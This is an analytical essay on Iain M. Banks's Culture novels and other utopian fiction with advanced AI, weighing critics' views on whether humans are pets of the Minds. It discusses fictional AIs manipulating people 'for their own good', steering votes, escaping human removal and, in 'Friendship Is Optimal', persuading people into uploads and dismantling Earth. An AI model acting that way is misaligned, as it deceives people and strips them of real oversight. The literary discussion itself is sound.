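If Heath is right, the Culture's success shows only that people find it hard to resist, which is also true of plenty of bad things. That makes the series much darker than most of its admirers suppose, since they tend to treat this success as a point in the Culture's favour. Heath and Amodei both start from that success, but they disagree about whether values spread because they are good or only because they are catchy. The novels can't settle the question, because Banks decided who would win.

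Heath probably overstates his argument when he says that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself. One reader replied to the essay that the Borg comparison fits any society, because every society, including the Idirans, tries to pass on its way of life. Most citizens of the Culture also have little to do with Contact. And a culture that spreads because it ends hunger and pain isn't much like a chain letter, because people have a good reason to adopt it. Heath's argument is strongest where people had no choice. The Chelgrians didn't know that Contact was behind their movement for equality, and nobody asked the people of Azad whether they wanted their empire to collapse.

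Another reader doubted that the Culture would win, arguing that the groups with the most children prevail in the long run and that liberal societies have few. Someone else pointed out that this works only if the children keep their parents' beliefs. A sect whose couples have four children each, but which loses half of them to the Culture, only replaces itself. So a culture that attracts enough outsiders can survive alongside groups with higher birth rates, which is roughly Heath's point.

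### Socialist, anarchist or liberal

Banks described the Culture as socialism within and anarchy without, and left-wing readers have generally accepted this description. *Iain Banks & The Culture* (Arnott, 2011) opens with a passage from Banks's novella *The State of the Art*, in which a Contact agent visiting Earth in the 1970s wants to interfere as much as possible. She hopes to frighten the generals with a programme worthy of Trotsky and a future that is "a bright, bright red".

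Jacobs disagrees with this label. He thinks the Culture's philosophy is liberalism, "writ not just large but as large as possible". Its citizens can live however they like, but it also spreads its values to societies that haven't asked for them, by force if necessary. Jacobs calls this foreign policy neoconservatism on the greatest imaginable scale and thinks its closest parallel is George W. Bush's. The comparison would have annoyed Banks, who despised Bush and destroyed his own passport in protest at the invasion of Iraq. Jacobs answers that Bush was not a Mind, and that Banks thought the Culture's values did deserve to spread.

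The critic Paul Graham Raven is using Jacobs's argument to reread all of Banks's science fiction. In *cultural critique commencing* (November 2026), he wrote that the argument explained something that had puzzled him for years, which was how both left-wing fans and market-fundamentalist technology bosses could hold up the Culture as a model. He argues that the Culture is liberal, and that both groups are much closer to the liberal centre than they would like to think.

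This explanation may be partly true. People on the left and in Silicon Valley do tend to agree that adults should be able to choose how to live, and nearly everyone likes the idea of plenty. A simpler possibility is that each group admires different parts of the Culture and ignores the rest. Socialists can point to the absence of money and owners, libertarians to the absence of laws and taxes, and technologists to the Minds. They are all describing real features of the Culture, which is socialist about property, anarchist in having no state, and liberal about personal freedom. Either way, a society that so many people can claim will get mentioned a lot.

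Boucher and McAvan think the attraction is more sinister. In their view, many people at AI companies believe that AI will cause severe disruption before it produces abundance. Someone who believes this needs a reason to accept the harm that comes first. Special Circumstances secretly does terrible things for the sake of a society that officially abhors them. Boucher and McAvan compare this to the "state of exception", an idea from the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who held that the real ruler is whoever can decide that the normal rules don't apply. They think the novels treat the idea with a good deal of irony, but that a reader who misses it can conclude that it is acceptable to manipulate people for their own good.

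It's a fair description of Special Circumstances, but there is very little evidence that it describes what executives get from the books. None of the remarks that Boucher and McAvan quote from Hassabis, Amodei, Bezos or Musk mentions Special Circumstances. Boucher and McAvan also infer a lot from the name of Musk's family office, Excession. In the novel, the Excession is a mysterious object far more powerful than the Culture, so they suggest that Musk sees himself as a superior intellect beyond ordinary morality. He might have chosen the name just because he likes the book. Elsewhere they are more careful, and say that fiction gives the industry a ready-made way to justify its plans but doesn't determine what it does.

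### The complaint that executives misread the books

A lot of recent criticism makes a broader charge, that technology leaders read science fiction without understanding it. Ali Rıza Taşkale made this case in *The Looting of Science Fiction* (2026), an essay for Aeon. One of his examples is Zuckerberg, who renamed his company Meta after the metaverse, the virtual world in Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Stephenson had invented it as a consolation for people whose society had collapsed under corporate control. Taşkale argues that the aesthetics were made real without the warnings.

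The complaint works well for *Snow Crash* but needs some changes to fit Banks, because the Culture isn't a warning. Banks said that he would love to live there, so an executive who thinks it looks wonderful has understood him. But executives leave out the politics. Carroll calls Musk a "bad fan", a phrase from the critic Emily Nussbaum, and doubts that Musk has learned the right lessons from Banks, even if he has read him. One MetaFilter user had a similar complaint about Amodei's essay, which in their view asked what would happen if we had both AGI and "fully automated luxury space communism". AGI would not automatically bring about that kind of society.

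In *Summer 2026*, an editorial for a science fiction journal, Ian Campbell (2026) writes that he used to think the billionaires were bad readers, but now believes they understand the message, disdain it, and take whatever they can use. His evidence includes Musk's flat statement that Banks was not a socialist, which is hard to reconcile with Banks's own label for the Culture or his published defence of economic planning. Musk has probably come across the darker interpretation as well, since he posted in October 2023 that Heath's essay was "Worth reading", but the post doesn't prove that he finished the essay. Outsiders can't tell whether he missed Banks's politics or ignored them, though the practical result is much the same.

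The historian Jill Lepore also thinks that these leaders read a lot of science fiction and read it badly. In an interview with Scientific American (Kane, in *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*), she described an "Artificial State" in which machines govern people without their consent, and the machines belong to corporations owned by people nobody elected. Her favourite fictional version is E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, where a machine provides everything until it breaks down and everybody dies. Forster's people depend on their machine about as much as Banks's depend on the Minds, so dependence alone doesn't make a society good or bad. Ownership, which is part of Lepore's definition, does distinguish the Culture from anything an AI company could build by itself. The Culture's Minds are citizens with one vote each, and nobody owns them.

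Ferguson says anyone who wants to understand AI must read Banks, but he puts the Culture novels on the same list as William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, which features malignant corporate supercomputers. He wants readers to know the range of things that might happen, and he leaves open in his column whether AI will bring prosperity or disaster. This is a more cautious use of the books than Musk's, and it doesn't require anyone to believe Banks was right.

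### Which explanation fits best

Science fiction readers had already made the Culture their usual example before its famous fans spoke about it, so those fans don't explain the original choice. Yudkowsky was calling Banks the one to beat years before Zuckerberg, Musk or Amodei said anything about him in public. These fans have surely brought the books new readers since then, and Ferguson expects Banks's estate to have done very well out of Musk's interview.

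The Culture became the usual example partly because of the novels' literary quality. The books are exciting, and although Yudkowsky thought they were very uneven, he also thought Banks's willingness to criticise his own utopia saved them from being propaganda. *In honour of Iain M. Banks, discover The Culture* (Jack Ferguson, 2013) reports that after Banks announced his illness, his friend and fellow novelist Ken MacLeod said Banks's work had become part of how many readers think and feel about the world. Few utopian writers get that sort of devotion. But Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* is at least as admired, and Jacobs considers it a similarly honest picture of a flawed utopia. Her anarchists live on a barren planet where they have to share to survive, so the novel, though great, isn't much help to someone who wants to know what to do with a superintelligence.

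Detail matters more, because it lets people argue about particulars. Someone who wonders how the Culture would handle a murderer or a shortage of concert tickets can look it up. Plenty of other invented worlds are just as detailed, but Banks is unusual in asking how advanced technology would change a society. Frank Herbert's *Dune* has an emperor and feuding noble houses, and Heath complains that its energy weapons would destroy the feudal system. He thinks most famous science fiction also puts ancient Rome in space.

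The central role of AI in the Culture novels therefore seems to be the best single explanation. Anyone who wants to discuss a good future with superintelligence needs an example in which very clever and mostly kind machines affect everyday life, with enough detail to stay useful in a long discussion. The timing also fits, since the first group to treat Banks as the standard already expected superintelligence.

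It is harder to say how much the lack of competition adds to the Culture's reputation. Without rivals, it would be the usual example whatever its merits, and once everyone in a conversation knows it, it's convenient to keep using it. If other novels describe a good future with advanced AI in as much detail, then habit and famous fans must account for more of the Culture's reputation than the dates suggest.

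## Whether the Culture is a good goal

Yudkowsky called Banks the one to beat, but most of *Amputation of Destiny* criticizes the Culture. Some of his complaints come from a wider theory of what makes life fun and concern details that Banks could have changed. He argues that life there isn't very hard or surprising, and that people who want something ask a Mind for it instead of working out how to get it. They also live for four hundred years without getting smarter, then die. His main complaint is about the Minds.

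### People whom nobody needs

Yudkowsky explains this complaint by comparing the Culture's Minds to Aslan, the great talking lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. In the book, four children help Aslan overthrow a witch who has imposed an endless winter on Narnia. But Aslan had gathered and led the armies before the children arrived, and he defeats the witch. Yudkowsky thinks the children contribute little, and that the plot would make more sense without Aslan, because the children could then lead the armies themselves.

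He isn't objecting to the way Minds manipulate people, which better rules might prevent. He asks readers to imagine the same health, wealth and freedom with no Minds around to take over the role of main character, and whether they would prefer that. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People with ordinary human emotions need to be needed.
2. A Mind could do anything useful that a person in the Culture does, and do it better and faster.
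3. If someone invents a role to make a person feel useful, and a Mind could do the job in a moment, the role doesn't meet the need.
4. So people like this shouldn't share a playing field with superintelligences. Either the superintelligences should stay off it, or the people should have different emotions.

Banks answered the third premise in *Look to Windward*. Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes* reproduces a conversation in which the composer Ziller asks the Mind that runs the Orbital why anyone should write a symphony if a Mind can write one too. The Mind tells him to think like a mountain climber. Some climbers struggle for days to reach a summit and find people picnicking there who came by aircraft. The climbers could have flown too, but they wanted the climb. The Mind adds that listeners care whether one of their own species wrote the music. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a similar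 point about chess, which people still play in tournaments although computers are better at it.

This seems right about games, art and most relationships. A child wants her own father at the school play, even if a Mind would be a better audience. It works less well when the result is what matters. Someone who wants to rescue people from a tyrant should want the rescue done by whoever can do it best, and in the Culture that is never a human. *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review by the critic Abigail Nussbaum, describes a minor character who discovers a plot against the Orbital and sets off to save everyone. He dies almost at once, and the Mind already had the plot under control.

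This is awkward for Banks, because he relies on good works to stop people feeling useless. Yudkowsky adds that preventing suffering can't give life a lasting purpose, since there might one day be none left to prevent. He thinks a life has to be good enough to need no such justification, and that if life in the Culture isn't, the Culture should change it.

Another reader disputed the second premise and argued that people do need the Minds for protection. This reader said there will always be people who want to overturn a society for their own benefit, and blamed them for the collapse of past civilisations. That is a good reason to have a very powerful protector, but it doesn't show that the protector has to be a person, and Yudkowsky's own proposal includes a superintelligence that isn't one.

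The same reader suggested that people could stay useful through trade. Even if one country is better than another at making everything, both can gain if each concentrates on what it is relatively good at, which economists call comparative advantage. Somebody replied with an example in which the resources that support one human could support one Mind instead. In a year, a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, while a human can make one of either. A Mind and a human together could make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, but two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. So trade keeps people useful only while there is some limit on the number of Minds.

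Others rejected the first premise. One reader expected never to be the main character, with or without Minds, and only wanted the story to continue. Another complained that Yudkowsky was only stating his own intuitions, which probably differed from most people's. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know what else an argument about ultimate preferences could consist of, besides describing the alternatives so that people can see which they like. That's reasonable, but it means the argument won't persuade anyone who likes the Culture as he describes it.

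Yudkowsky would rather have people grow into Minds themselves, at whatever speed is good for them, and decide later what sort of galaxy to create. New people might then start out as Minds, or have emotions that let them live happily alongside greater ones. Until then, he wants any superintelligence to lack consciousness, if possible. He argues that nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of conscious being, and he doesn't want to make that decision for everyone else.

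A reader called Zubon pointed out that if six billion people choose how fast to grow, at least one will want to grow as fast as possible. That person will become a Mind well before anyone else, and can then make all other human efforts pointless. Yudkowsky had already thought of this, and suggested separating people who grow too fast from the rest or slowing down their experience of time. If one person's abilities double every year and everyone else's double every ten years, the fast one could run at a tenth of normal speed and keep level with the others in calendar time. A later reader objected that people would probably care a great deal about how fast they were running, and those at different speeds might hardly be able to talk to each other.

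Either solution also needs something strong enough to enforce a speed limit on everybody. Another reader preferred the Culture because it has millions of Minds with no single goal, while Narnia has only one Aslan. In that respect, Yudkowsky's proposal is closer to Narnia than the Culture is. An unconscious enforcer might not take the leading role away from people, but the people it slowed down might not notice that it was unconscious.

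### The Culture as a dystopia

*The Culture novels as a dystopia* is by the blogger Boris the Brave, who likes to read novels against their obvious meaning. He follows two rules. Most of the novels take the perspective of Culture members, so he believes claims about their society only if events in the books confirm them. He also refuses to explain anything by saying that the story needed it. His argument has four premises:

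1. People in the Culture are far more alike than such a huge population should be.
2. Anyone could raise an army of clones and teach them to do the same, yet nobody has overrun the Culture this way.
3. Minds occasionally drift so far from the Culture's values that the other Minds destroy them, so what keeps the rest in line is force.
4. The Culture still has the values of its founding Minds.

He concludes that the Minds control the population completely, and have trapped people in "a sugar bowl they don't even realise they are in".

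The second rule weakens this argument, because Banks chose to write adventure stories about a few unusual people, and it isn't very surprising that they don't include every type of human being. Some of the evidence is still interesting, though, and some of the four premises fit what Banks wrote better than others.

In criticizing the Culture's uniformity, the post claims that it has about 100,000 times as many people as Earth. Banks's figure of thirty trillion is only about 3,700 times as many, but that should still be enough to include some very strange people. The post's best example is that the Culture seems to have no sociopaths and has to recruit an outsider when it needs one. Banks contradicts this in his 1994 essay, writing that Contact employs a few of the Culture's own antisocial citizens, mostly in Special Circumstances. He also describes eras when people changed themselves or their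 children into a variety of physical sub-species. People in the Culture also disagree with each other. One reader replying to the post remembered two groups in *Look to Windward* that argue for centuries over a huge cable-car project.

A dispute about cable cars is a fairly tame example, and it may even support the critic's claim that the Culture's subcultures never threaten to destabilise it. Banks joked near the end of his essay that his humanoids seem to show "no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry". So the Culture's people are uniform, at least in lacking the nastier traits.

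The post's guess is that genetic changes explain this. Most of the inherited changes that Banks lists are physical, although his remark about removing genes for xenophobia fits the guess. Language is a better documented influence. Banks told Roberts that Marain was supposed to be free of cultural bias but contained encouragements to think clearly, rationally and even humanely, and he admitted that this made it "not really culturally neutral at all". A second commentary in The New Atlantis calls the language a subtle but immensely powerful training in "correct" ideology. Every society trains its children, and most people would be glad if theirs grew up less bigoted. The Culture is unusual because its teachers are so much cleverer than their pupils that the pupils may never be able to judge what they are taught.

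The post is partly right about the birth rate. One child each is only a convention, and some people presumably have more. But Banks also describes a rule that would stop an army of indoctrinated clones. If a parent mistreats a child, including by denying them an education, people close to the family may supervise the child's upbringing, usually with help from a Mind and after a small democratic process. So there is a block, as the post suggests, but Banks states it openly and it mostly exists to protect children. It wouldn't stop a patient group that had ten children per couple and educated them all well. Unlimited reproduction would eventually be a problem for any society, and Banks just assumes that hardly anyone wants it.

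The third premise is the most convincing. The post uses evidence from *Excession* (1996), the novel with the most detail on how the Minds deal with one another, to argue that they have not solved alignment even for themselves. They can't or won't inspect each other's motives, so they find out about a bad Mind only after it acts. Dissident Minds behave because they can predict that they would lose a fight.

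However, force is the last resort. Many odd Minds, known as Eccentrics, live in peace without fully sharing the Culture's values. In *Excession*, a ship called the *Grey Area* breaks one of the Minds' strongest taboos by reading people's thoughts without permission. The other ships punish it by giving it an obscene nickname and avoiding it. Human societies also rely on good upbringing for most people, disapproval for some and force for a few, and that alone doesn't make them dystopias. The post shows that the Minds' good behaviour isn't guaranteed, which is a real weakness in a society that depends on it so heavily.

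The Culture has changed its mind about many things in nine thousand years, but its founding values seem to have stayed the same. Banks says it has been through periods when people lived mostly in virtual worlds or merged closely with machines, and that the more traditional lifestyle in the novels is probably temporary. The Peace faction left over the war with the Idirans, and the Zetetic Elench left because its members wanted to be changed by the civilisations they met rather than to change them. Banks expected the Culture's rough steady state to last for thousands of generations.

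That is stability but not quite lock-in, because the novels never show a majority trying to change those values. Still, there is reason to suspect such an attempt would fail. Nussbaum describes a passage in *Look to Windward* about how AIs always reflect the core assumptions of the society that builds them. Since Minds design new Minds, each generation should pass on roughly the values it started with.

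### Whether the humans are pets

Many readers who don't think the Culture is a dystopia are still uneasy about its humans' position. In *The Culture represents the place we might hope to get to* (Kattullus, 2014), a discussion on MetaFilter, one reader admired the books but felt humanity was "entirely redundant in its own civilization", and expected such a society to collapse under its own irrelevance. Another saw a lot of advantages in being the pet of a kindly master.

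Banks made the comparison himself. In a question-and-answer session that his publisher put online (Hachette, 2008), a reader asked what kept the Minds well behaved. Banks began his answer with the idea that they find us interesting "the way we find our pets". He also told The Courier that the computers fill the role of Greek gods, who are capricious and enjoy playing with humans' lives.

The word "pet" is an insult as well as a description, so it helps to say what would make it true. Comfort isn't enough, or every rich person with good servants would be a pet. What matters is who could overrule whom:

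1. If someone depends entirely on a much more capable being, and has no power to remove or overrule it, then they are in the position of a pet, however well it treats them.
2. People in the Culture depend entirely on the Minds.
3. People in the Culture have no power to remove or overrule the Minds.
4. So they are in the position of pets.

One reply to the objection that the Culture's humans are pets is that they can vote, resign and secede. An Orbital may have billions of human voters, and its controlling Mind gets one vote like everyone else, so the humans could easily outvote it. The Mind in *Look to Windward* tells Ziller that it will look after the Orbital for as long as the residents need it, or until it is "no longer welcome".

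But the residents have no way to enforce that promise. The Mind that carries out the result of a vote also runs everything else on the Orbital, including the network on which people debate the question. Present-day governments, even dictatorships, depend on many soldiers and officials who can refuse to obey, whereas a Mind doesn't need any. Banks told Roberts that technology in the Culture is absolutely at the command of its people, but he meant unthinking machines, which he distinguished from the Minds.

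The end of the same novel makes the promise look even weaker. The Mind, which has been grieving for eight hundred years over what it did in the Idiran war, decides to destroy itself. Jacobs notes that it first makes sure its chosen successor will take care of the Orbital. So the ruler of billions of people picked the next one, and Jacobs mentions no vote. The Mind had truthfully assured Ziller that it intended to spend the rest of its existence on the Orbital, but he was unlikely to guess how short that would be.

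People can leave the Culture, even if they lose its technology, and they can fly ships that no AI controls. Large groups can secede too. The Peace faction did, and it still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. But when a habitat secedes, its Mind goes with it. The Peace faction's members escaped one group of Minds and their war, but they still live with other Minds, and nothing suggests that they could remove those Minds from power.

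The third premise therefore seems true of force but not of ordinary decisions. The Minds let people overrule them on most matters, though nobody could force them to keep doing so. "Guests", which Banks uses for the people on starships, may be a better word than "pets". A guest in a good hotel can complain, ask for a different room or check out, but can't dismiss the manager.

Jacobs noticed that Minds deal very successfully with people inside the Culture but are often surprised by outsiders, including the Chelgrians, whose civil war they failed to foresee. He infers that their power is largely the power of control. They can predict people who speak their language and use their drugs, but are much worse at managing anyone else. If he is right, the Minds' role is closer to owning a pet than to running a hotel. The Culture's votes are free, but the Minds can usually predict the results, partly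 because they helped to shape the voters.

Nussbaum sees the relationship almost the other way round. In her reading, citizens want the Culture to interfere in other societies because it gives their lives some meaning. The Minds interfere for them and must live with the consequences, which they understand far better than humans can. She thinks this is why the Mind in *Look to Windward* wants to die. A being that suffers for centuries because it interfered on its citizens' behalf isn't much like a pet owner, and may be closer to a parent. This picture is sad, and it isn't obviously better for the humans, who resemble spoiled children.

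### How the first Minds became kind

All of this would matter less if people had good reason to be sure the Minds are kind. One MetaFilter reader wrote that the Culture is egalitarian because the Minds want it to be, and that Banks presumed they want this rather than explaining why.

Instead of explaining this, Banks argued that a curious machine would find a galaxy full of its own copies boring. But the Culture's AIs are curious only because their designers made them so. Banks goes further and claims that a uniform universe would horrify "any self-respecting AI", but this comes close to being true by definition, since an AI that was happy to fill the universe with copies of itself wouldn't count as self-respecting. Some machines in his fictional galaxy do copy themselves this way, and he expects more rounded intelligences to deal with them, which assumes that the rounded ones are already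 stronger. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* adds that the books contain many superintelligences outside the Culture that don't share its values, so being very intelligent doesn't make a machine good.

Even a curious machine may not need a varied galaxy. The Minds spend much of their time in Infinite Fun Space, where they invent and explore imaginary universes. A Mind that can entertain itself like that doesn't need thirty trillion real people to keep it from getting bored. So Banks stipulates that the Minds are curious, and separately that they are kind.

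The passage Nussbaum describes is the nearest thing to an alignment story in the novels. Some civilisations have tried to build a "Perfect AI", one with no cultural baggage at all, and it always Sublimes immediately. Every AI that stays in the galaxy must then have inherited something from its makers, so it makes sense that decent makers would produce decent Minds.

The idea is clever and would explain why the Culture's Minds are so fond of people, but it doesn't explain how the makers became decent enough or how they transferred the right part of their character. Humans have many traits that nobody would want in a being with godlike power. Real designers also can't assume that a badly made AI will leave for another dimension.

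Banks never intended to fill the gap. When Roberts asked how much conflict there had been in the Culture's history, he replied, "A lot, probably. I've never worked it out." He wanted to leave room for a story in that history, although he suspected that only the mature Culture really interested him. He also saw no point in arguing about whether AI was possible, because he thought it was inevitable unless some catastrophe prevented it. He said debates about what AI would be like were probably worth having as preparation, but essentially premature.

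That was a reasonable attitude for a novelist in 2010, but it limits how much anyone can learn from him about making superintelligences safe. It also affects more than the account of the transition, because the Culture keeps building new Minds, and each one has to turn out well or meet enough others that did.

Even the successful Minds may not be kind to everyone. At the end of *Look to Windward*, the Culture sends an artificial assassin after one of the Chelgrians who opposed it. The assassin kills him in an extremely gruesome way, then lingers to watch the body. Nobody else is there to be frightened by the killing, and Jacobs can't find any reason for the cruelty. He wonders whether Banks was being careless or was suggesting that something had gone wrong in Special Circumstances. Either way, people inside the Culture have never been the Minds' enemies, so they don't know how the Minds would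 treat them if they were.

### Objections that any such society would face

Quite a few of these objections would disappear if the Culture changed but kept its Minds. Banks could have let people grow steadily cleverer, and some already have their personalities copied into machines. The residents of an Orbital could choose the next Mind from several candidates. Special Circumstances could publish its secret operations after fifty years, and children could learn a language that no Mind had designed. The Culture could decide, as Yudkowsky recommends, that a happy life needs no good works to justify it. These changes would make the Culture a better goal, and none would require new technology.

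The objections that remain apply to nearly any society with superintelligences. Its people would live alongside something that could do most useful work better than they could. Their votes would count only while the superintelligences, or whoever controlled them, accepted the result. Yudkowsky's unconscious superintelligence might spare people's pride, but people would depend on it just as much. A society could ban superintelligences, but it would have to do without the abundance that the Minds provide and enforce the ban for as long as anyone could build one.

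Getting the first Minds right is also a problem for everybody, and it seems more serious than the loss of dignity. If people had strong evidence that the Minds would stay kind, being unable to remove them would be a fairly small drawback compared with four hundred years of health and freedom. Without that evidence, the right to vote wouldn't protect people for long.

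## Other fiction that describes a good future with advanced AI

Other writers have described futures that many readers would like to live in. Four questions help compare these futures with the Culture: whether there are superintelligences, whether readers see ordinary life, who holds power, and how that future came about. Banks answered the first three in detail and mostly skipped the last.

Some of the candidates come from readers of Karnofsky who thought the shortage was exaggerated. They sent him suggestions after he wrote about how badly utopias usually go. His *Utopia links* lists several of them, including stories that few people outside a small online circle have heard of.

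### Famous societies without superintelligences

*Star Trek* is the one rival clearly better known than the Culture. It began on television in 1966, and most of its heroes serve the United Federation of Planets, an alliance with an elected president. By the twenty-fourth century, machines called replicators make food and most other goods on request. Earth has no poverty, and its people don't need money and say they work to better themselves.

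The series also explains how this happened. A world war devastates Earth in the twenty-first century, and afterwards an engineer flies the first ship faster than light. Passing aliens notice the flight and land to make contact. In the 1996 film *First Contact*, a visitor from the future says that this meeting unites humanity, and that poverty, disease and war will be gone within fifty years. This is a proper account of the transition, but people can't use it as a plan because it depends on a visit from friendly aliens.

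The Federation is a good future that contains advanced AI, but the writers rarely let the AI change how anybody lives. In a 1988 episode, an engineer asks the ship's computer for an opponent who could defeat Data, the crew's android, and the computer creates a conscious one. A computer that can create a conscious mind on request could presumably also run the ship, but humans still give the orders. In a 1968 episode that does put a computer in command, the computer kills the crew of another starship. Viewers also see much more of officers at work than of civilians at home.

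Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974) has no advanced AI, but few novels explain an imagined society as thoroughly. Revolutionaries on the planet Urras caused so much trouble that its governments gave them the moon, Anarres. More than 150 years later, their descendants live there without laws, money or private property. They eat in common dining halls and sleep in dormitories or small shared rooms. A central office uses computers to match people with jobs, which anyone can refuse. Most people also do a share of the unpleasant work, usually one day in ten.

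In practice, refusing is hard. Shevek, the physicist hero, spends years apart from his partner because a famine makes them both accept distant postings. A jealous senior colleague controls what he can publish, although nobody on Anarres officially controls anything. Shevek comes to think that fear of the neighbours' opinion has become a government that nobody can vote out. The Culture also uses disapproval instead of laws, but Banks treats this mostly as a joke about party invitations, while Le Guin examines how disapproval harms someone who depends on his neighbours for food and work.

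Writers in socialist countries imagined detailed good futures before either of them. In Ivan Yefremov's Soviet novel *Andromeda* (1957), a communist Earth exchanges messages with distant civilisations, and councils of specialists manage the economy. Children grow up in boarding schools, but women who would rather raise their own can move to an Island of Mothers. People who don't want to live in this society can settle on an Island of Oblivion, where life is much simpler. More than twenty years before the first Culture novel appeared, Arkady and Boris Strugatsky wrote about agents from another communist Earth working secretly on a medieval planet.

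Many such works are barely known in English. A 2024 issue of SFRA Review, a journal of science fiction research, included articles on a socialist utopian novel from East Germany, a utopian story from Turkey, and cybernetics in Chinese science fiction of the early 1960s. It also discussed M. E. O'Brien and Eman Abdelhadi's *Everything for Everyone* (2022), which consists of invented interviews with people who lived through a revolution in New York between 2052 and 2072. Unlike a Culture novel, the book is mainly about the transition to a new society.

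Yudkowsky also created a good society of his own, which LessWrong's *dath ilan* describes as a parallel Earth whose people are much better at coordinating. Instead of using banks like ours, they keep their savings in shares, and the system automatically sells some of those shares to pay for each purchase. They have deliberately held back computing because of the danger from AI, so this good future depends on not having a superintelligence yet. Readers learn a lot about dath ilan from characters who end up in worse places and are baffled by how badly everyone there cooperates. Banks set his stories at the edges of the Culture for a similar reason.

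### Nations without territory

Ada Palmer's *Terra Ignota*, a four-novel series published between 2016 and 2021, differs from the Culture mainly in its politics. It takes place in 2454, after about three centuries of near-total peace. The normal working week is twenty hours, though people who love their jobs work much more. Most people live in shared households instead of nuclear families.

The political system depends on fast transport. Flying cars can circle the planet in 4.2 hours, so no two places are much more than two hours apart, and someone can live in Chile and work in Japan. Once people's daily lives weren't tied to one country, governments didn't need to be tied to land either. After a series of religious wars, voluntary nations called Hives replaced the old states. Members of different Hives live among each other all over the world, sometimes in the same house, and each Hive has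 its own laws and government.

The seven Hives disagree about nearly everything. The Masons have an absolute monarch who keeps the choice of successor secret. The Mitsubishi give members votes according to how much property they own. Humanist leaders hold power in proportion to the votes they receive, so one very popular president can hold more than half of it.

People who don't want to join a Hive can choose among three sets of laws. The Black Laws apply to everybody and forbid only a few things, such as causing great loss of life, harming a child or cutting somebody off from help. The Gray Laws also forbid ordinary violence and theft, and the White Laws further forbid recreational drugs and some sexual activities. Children live under the Gray Laws until they pass an exam and choose for themselves.

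Palmer's world is a framework vision with much more detail than usual, and its right to leave is unusually easy to use. People who dislike a law can leave their government without moving home, whereas people who leave the Culture lose its technology and usually have to travel a long way.

Someone still has to enforce the right to leave. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that this enforcer must be able to overrule every community, and that nobody can opt out of it. Palmer's Hives have a global senate to do this. But readers eventually learn that the Hives' leaders have also kept the peace by secretly assassinating a few people to prevent wars that would kill many more. The discovery of these killings helps start a world war. People could choose their government, but they couldn't opt out of the assassinations because hardly anyone knew about them.

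The survey also describes the risk that ways of life that compete successfully will crowd out the rest, even if everyone remains free to leave. There are signs of this in the novels, where an environmental Hive has merged into the Mitsubishi and the Humanists began as two groups, one devoted to sport and the other to theatre.

None of this involves a superintelligence. The closest thing is the set-sets, people whose nervous systems were rewired in childhood so that they could work directly with computers. Some of them run the cars, and a large movement wants to stop anyone from creating more, since a child can't consent. So Palmer doesn't show how the Hives would cope with something far cleverer than their leaders, but she does show how fragile they would be. When the cars stop during the war, distance matters again, and a superintelligence that controlled the cars could stop them at any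 time.

### People who live as software

Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) begins in 2975, when most people are software. They live in polises, computers that each host a community in simulated surroundings. Some descend from humans who moved in during the late twenty-first century, when tiny machines could first take a body apart and copy the brain's information into a computer. Others have never had bodies. People with biological bodies still live on Earth, though many have changed their genes, and a third group lives mostly in the asteroid belt as human-shaped robots.

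A citizen of a polis can think about 800 times faster than a biological person, and so experience eighty years in about five weeks. Nobody has to live at that speed, and in one polis people have slowed themselves down so much that they can watch continents drift.

Each polis has a charter that sets out its aims and its attitude to the physical world. Citizens of Konishi polis care mostly about abstract mathematics and consider even simulated touch a violation of autonomy. Another polis, Carter-Zimmerman, studies the real universe. Citizens who stop agreeing with their polis's charter can move to another polis, which is easier for them than for people with bodies because they are software and can be transmitted.

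*Post-scarcity optimism in science fiction*, an essay comparing Egan with Banks, explains why both societies have enough for everyone. Banks gives his people kindly superintelligences and almost free energy. Egan's citizens need very few resources and have lost interest in endless expansion. The essay says that their intelligence stays human-like, apart perhaps from its speed. That speed alone might make them superintelligences by some definitions, but nothing stands above them as the Minds stand above the Culture's people. Yudkowsky's complaint about the Minds hardly applies to Egan's citizens, because they make their own discoveries and mistakes.

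Some of the mistakes are terrible. Astronomers learn that a burst of radiation will reach Earth within four days and destroy its atmosphere. Two citizens borrow robot bodies to warn the biological people and offer to move them into the polises. A diplomat persuades many of them that the offer is a trick, only a small number accept in time, and most of Earth's people die. Special Circumstances would probably have tricked them into safety instead of relying on persuasion, as Egan's citizens do.

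The right to leave also becomes harder to define. One of the two messengers, traumatised by the deaths, installs self-reinforcing beliefs that remove any concern for the physical world. After that, no argument can persuade this person to leave the polis. Freedom to move doesn't prevent this lock-in of a single mind. Later, Carter-Zimmerman sends a thousand copies of itself to the stars, so copies of the same citizen can leave in different directions.

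"Chaser 6", a story of about twelve pages by Alicorn, takes copying further. Everyone in it is a digital person who can run as several copies at once. Karnofsky explains that people often fix a copy in a mood that suits one activity, such as gardening or studying, and that a "memory weave" gives each copy's memories to all the others. This could make any chore pleasant, since it would always be done by a copy in the mood for it. It is less clear whether it would be good to be a copy that only ever feels like gardening, though the person as a whole would remember everything else too. Karnofsky enjoyed the story and expected it to sound like a utopia to some readers and a dystopia to others.

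### When one AI is in charge

Two stories first published online give a single AI almost total control, and readers judge them in opposite ways. In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2002), a programmer builds a computer that must obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm. The computer learns to control matter directly and applies this law to everyone at once. Nobody can die any more, and people can have nearly anything they ask for. Caroline, an old woman who was dying of cancer, becomes young again. She spends centuries arranging violent deaths for herself, and the computer always brings her back. She hates this existence and sets out to end it.

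*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by a writer who uses the name Iceman, has a sillier premise but is harder to dismiss. A games company builds an AI to run an online game based on the children's series *My Little Pony*. The AI's only aim is to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies. It isn't allowed to move people into the game without their consent, but it is extremely good at persuading them to live there for ever. Each person who agrees becomes a pony in a world designed to suit them, with friends who really like them. Eventually the AI takes the Earth apart to make more computers, and it treats aliens that don't meet its definition of human as raw material.

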